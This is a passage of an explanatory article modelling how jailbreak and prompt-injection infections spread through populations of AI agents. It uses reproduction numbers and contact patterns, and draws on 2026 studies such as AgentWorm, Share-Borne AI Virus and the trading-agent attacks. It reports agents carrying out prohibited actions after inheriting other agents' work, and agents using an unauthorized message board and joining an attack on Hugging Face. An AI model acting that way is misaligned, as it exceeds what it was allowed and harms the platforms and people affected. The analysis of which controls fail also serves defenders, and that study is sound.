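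The Agent Smith paper also calls random pairwise chat a "proof-of-concept" for interaction between agents. Few real agents are paired with a random partner each round. In other networks, an infection still dies out if its reproduction number is 1 or less, but the formula β ≤ 2γ does not carry over, because the 2 comes from the rules of the pairwise chat.

### How contact patterns change the condition

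Gu and colleagues derived the condition for only one contact rule. The versions below come from repeating their derivation with other rules.

If either partner can infect the other, the rate of new infections doubles and the condition tightens to β ≤ γ. A defense barely strong enough to stop one-way infection would then leave a reproduction number of 2.

More generally, suppose that each carrier exposes k other agents per round, and that each exposure turns a clean agent into a carrier with probability β. Then

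dc/dt = kβc(1 − c) − γc

and the infection dies out if kβ ≤ γ. One-way random pairing is the case where k is 1/2, since a carrier is the questioner in half of the rounds.

| Contact rule | Die-out condition | Highest β that a γ of 0.5 can stop |
|---|---|---|
| One random partner, infection only from questioner to answerer | β ≤ 2γ | 100% |
| One random partner, infection either way | β ≤ γ | 50% |
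| Five other agents per round | 5β ≤ γ | 10% |
| Message board, 20 readers per post | 20β ≤ γ | 2.5% |

In the message-board example, each carrier writes one infected post per round, and 20 other agents read it. A γ of 0.5 is high enough only if β, the share of readers who catch the infection, is at most 2.5%. The γ of 0.86 estimated for FLP would raise that limit only to 4.3%. If β were 10%, each post would create two new carriers, so the infection would grow even if operators cleaned every carrier right after its first post.

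A board also keeps posts after their authors have recovered. If 20 new agents read a post in each of five rounds, it reaches 100 agents even if its author is cleaned after the first round, so operators would have to delete the post as well. But the formula assumes that carriers keep reaching clean agents. If the same 20 agents read everything, many exposures soon go to agents that are already carriers, and the infection spreads more slowly than the formula predicts.

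Broadcast channels are common among trading agents. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) used published success rates for attacks hidden in the material that agents read. They conclude that a channel with ten readers is enough for one compromised agent to start an outbreak, even if the agents run the model that resisted such attacks best in one benchmark. In the simplest case, where a carrier sends one message to ten readers, an outbreak needs a β above 10%.

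The die-out condition doesn't cover shared news, one of the six channels between agents that Wang and Saxena list. A false news item can reach many agents at once, without passing from agent to agent. Of the 15 published trading designs they reviewed, 14 use news as an input. In their simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents.

If such an outside source converts each clean agent with probability h per round, the share of carriers settles at h/(h + γ) even when agents never infect each other. This share is 9% when h is 0.05 and γ is 0.5. Meeting the die-out condition cannot bring it to zero while the source remains.

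### When agents differ

A single k and a single β describe a population in which all agents are alike. If the agents differ, an infection may survive by moving back and forth between groups, even though it would die out within each group alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) illustrates this with two classes of agent. Networked agents can write messages and shared files. The other agents are more isolated, but they use some of what the networked agents produce, and their own output can reach the networked agents. The table gives the average number of new carriers that one carrier creates before it recovers.

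| Class of the carrier | New networked carriers | New isolated carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Matsuoka made up these numbers for illustration. Within each class, a carrier creates fewer than one new carrier of its own kind (0.75 and 0.45), so someone who checked the classes separately would conclude that both were safe.

Following one networked carrier around the loop gives a different answer. It starts a chain of infections among networked agents that totals 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 carriers, including itself. Those four create 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated carriers, which start chains among isolated agents that total 1.6/(1 − 0.45), or about 2.9 carriers. These then create 2.9 × 0.55, or about 1.6, new networked carriers. The infection grows because one networked carrier has led to about 1.6 others.

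The table is a reproduction matrix. Its largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number for the whole population, the factor by which carriers multiply from one generation to the next once the mix of classes has settled. Here it is 1.092, less than 1.6 because a trip around the loop takes at least two generations. It falls to 0.381 with a second set of invented values, which represents isolated messaging, quarantined files and faster removal of carriers.

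Wu and colleagues give a formula for calculating such a matrix from measurements. Each entry is the rate at which a carrier of one class passes material to agents of another, multiplied by the chance that those agents adopt it and divided by the carrier's recovery rate. With only one class, this reduces to kβ/γ.

The same method shows how a few highly connected agents make the condition stricter. Suppose that 95% of agents have two contacts per round, 5% are hubs with 40, and infection can pass either way. The average is 3.9 contacts per agent, and hubs account for 2.0 of that, so about half of all contacts lead to a hub. If contacts are otherwise random, a new carrier has about 21.5 contacts on average. The condition is then 21.5β ≤ γ, which is more than five times as strict as it would be using the population average of 3.9.

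*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) found that position in the network had a strong effect in simulations where a word choice spread, rather than a jailbreak. The simulated agents imitated the recorded choices of four language models and had settled on one of two words. The researchers then added committed agents that always used the other word, and measured how many it took to change the population's choice. On the network with the most uneven connections, with 10,000 agents, the median share needed was 3% when the committed agents were at hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they were at the least connected points.

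For most of the models, networks were also easier to tip than fully mixed populations, where any agent could meet any other. With Phi-4, the median share needed to overturn the preferred word was 29% with full mixing but 13% when every agent had four fixed neighbors. Passaro and colleagues warn that tests with full mixing can therefore overstate robustness.

The hub result probably applies to jailbreaks too, since it agrees with the calculation above, but the effect of fixed neighbors may not. An agent in this game chooses its word based on its last five interactions, so a few neighbors that keep repeating the same word can get it to switch. A harmful image needs only one successful exposure to infect an agent, so exposing the same neighbor again usually adds little.

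### Estimates of spread in 2026 systems

The highest reproduction numbers come from *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an isolated test bed to test an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active instances. The attack succeeded in 40% to 84% of trials, depending on the language model, and chains of infection averaged three to nearly five hops in tests that stopped at five.

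Zhang and colleagues then projected how infection would spread among 40,000 agents if, in each cycle, every agent had five contacts and operators cleared 5% of infections. This gave reproduction numbers of 21 to 32, with about 95% or more of the agents infected in the long run. They had measured the success rates but assumed the contact and recovery rates. They expect slower spread in real use, where other messages compete for an agent's attention, people may notice odd requests, and some operators change the default settings.

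The plain formula kβ/γ would give even higher values, 40 to 84. Zhang and colleagues got lower ones by converting the rates per cycle into continuous rates. Both sets of values are so far above 1 that the choice of formula makes little difference here, but it matters near the threshold. With one contact per cycle, a 63% success rate and half of all infections cleared per cycle, their version predicts that the infection dies out, even though kβ is larger than γ.

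The disagreement is about timing. Under the conversion, clean-up in effect also catches agents infected in the same cycle, so the number of carriers changes by a factor of 1.63 × 0.5, or about 0.8. In Gu and colleagues' model, new carriers cannot recover until the next round, so the factor is 1 + 0.63 − 0.5, or about 1.1. An operator whose system is close to the threshold would need to know which order of events is realistic.

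*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates people who each have a private assistant. The assistants don't talk to each other directly and affect each other only through the documents that people share. In the three largest simulated settings, each with 30 assistants and three infected documents at the start, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% with Kimi-K2.6, and 90–100% with two other models.

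The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. At that rate, going from three carriers to 27 takes 48 steps. Under the Agent Smith rules, a perfect image would produce the same increase in a population of 30 in nine chat rounds. A time step is not the same as a chat round, but growth under the Agent Smith rules also isn't linear.

The main reason seems to be a shortage of contacts. In the smaller simulations, clean assistants that read an infected document adopted its content in 69–100% of cases, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of their reads were of infected documents. Spread was also very uneven. In the large simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected no one, while the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three biggest spreaders had more readers for its documents than any other assistant in its run.

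Linear growth among 30 assistants is only weak evidence against the exponential prediction. Assistants infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, which is enough for exponential growth while clean assistants are plentiful. But with three infected documents and only 30 assistants, clean ones become scarce within a few generations. A much larger simulation with the same reading patterns could show whether the growth speeds up.

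Documents also outlast the infections that produced them. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. The reproduction matrix can include documents as a second class, which assistants infect and which can infect assistants in turn. The infection then dies out if the number of documents each carrier infects, multiplied by the number of assistants each document infects, is 1 or less. Clearing an assistant's memory lowers the first number, but existing documents can still infect the assistant again. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore warns that memory resets alone do not end an outbreak.

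### What operators could measure and change

The model implies that operators can suppress an infection by reducing contacts, making recipients more resistant or removing infections faster. Several of these studies tested one change at a time, but none measured all three in one live deployment.

Contacts between agents include unplanned links. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups that developers use to evaluate agents. In one, two containers (software environments meant to keep programs apart) could exchange data over a shared network, and switching off the receiving container's network access stopped this. Wu and colleagues suggest that operators test for such links by writing a new marker in one run and checking whether another run can read it, including later runs that use the same storage.

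Agents have also made unplanned contact outside controlled tests. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Wu and colleagues don't treat the incident as proof of contagion, because the agents might have found the board independently or through shared inputs. But it does show that task assignments don't reliably predict which agents can reach each other.

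Passaro and colleagues recommend mapping who interacts with whom, which would show where the hubs are. Where agents strongly affect one another, Wang and Saxena propose automatic cut-offs and limits on how many recipients an agent can reach. Shared memory needs similar attention, since their code audit of seven trading systems found that four wrote to long-lived memory without checking the content.

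Recipients can look more resistant in ordinary safety tests than they are. Wu and colleagues gave four models 20 tasks each and counted how often they carried out a prohibited action. The rate was 0–5% on normal tasks and 10–90% when the researchers requested the action directly. It rose to 40–95% when a model took over another agent's unfinished work that was already heading toward the action. A test based only on direct requests would therefore tend to underestimate β. The experiment ran each task once per condition and covered only a single handoff, so it doesn't show how often recipients would pass the behavior on.

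For recovery, Wu and colleagues suggest stopping an affected agent's outgoing messages and then isolating or resetting it, but they did not test these measures. Zhang and colleagues tested two of OpenClaw's built-in controls. One of them, a restriction on which commands agents could run, blocked the harmful commands completely but, like an output filter, left agents able to carry and spread the infection. The infection still took hold in 75% of trials and was passed on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction.

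The other control is a sandbox that discards an agent's file changes when the session ends. In every trial, it stopped the infection from taking hold, so it brings β to zero for this attack, whatever the contact pattern. Zhang and colleagues then checked 82 public OpenClaw configuration files, 14 of them from active deployments, and found that none had the sandbox switched on.
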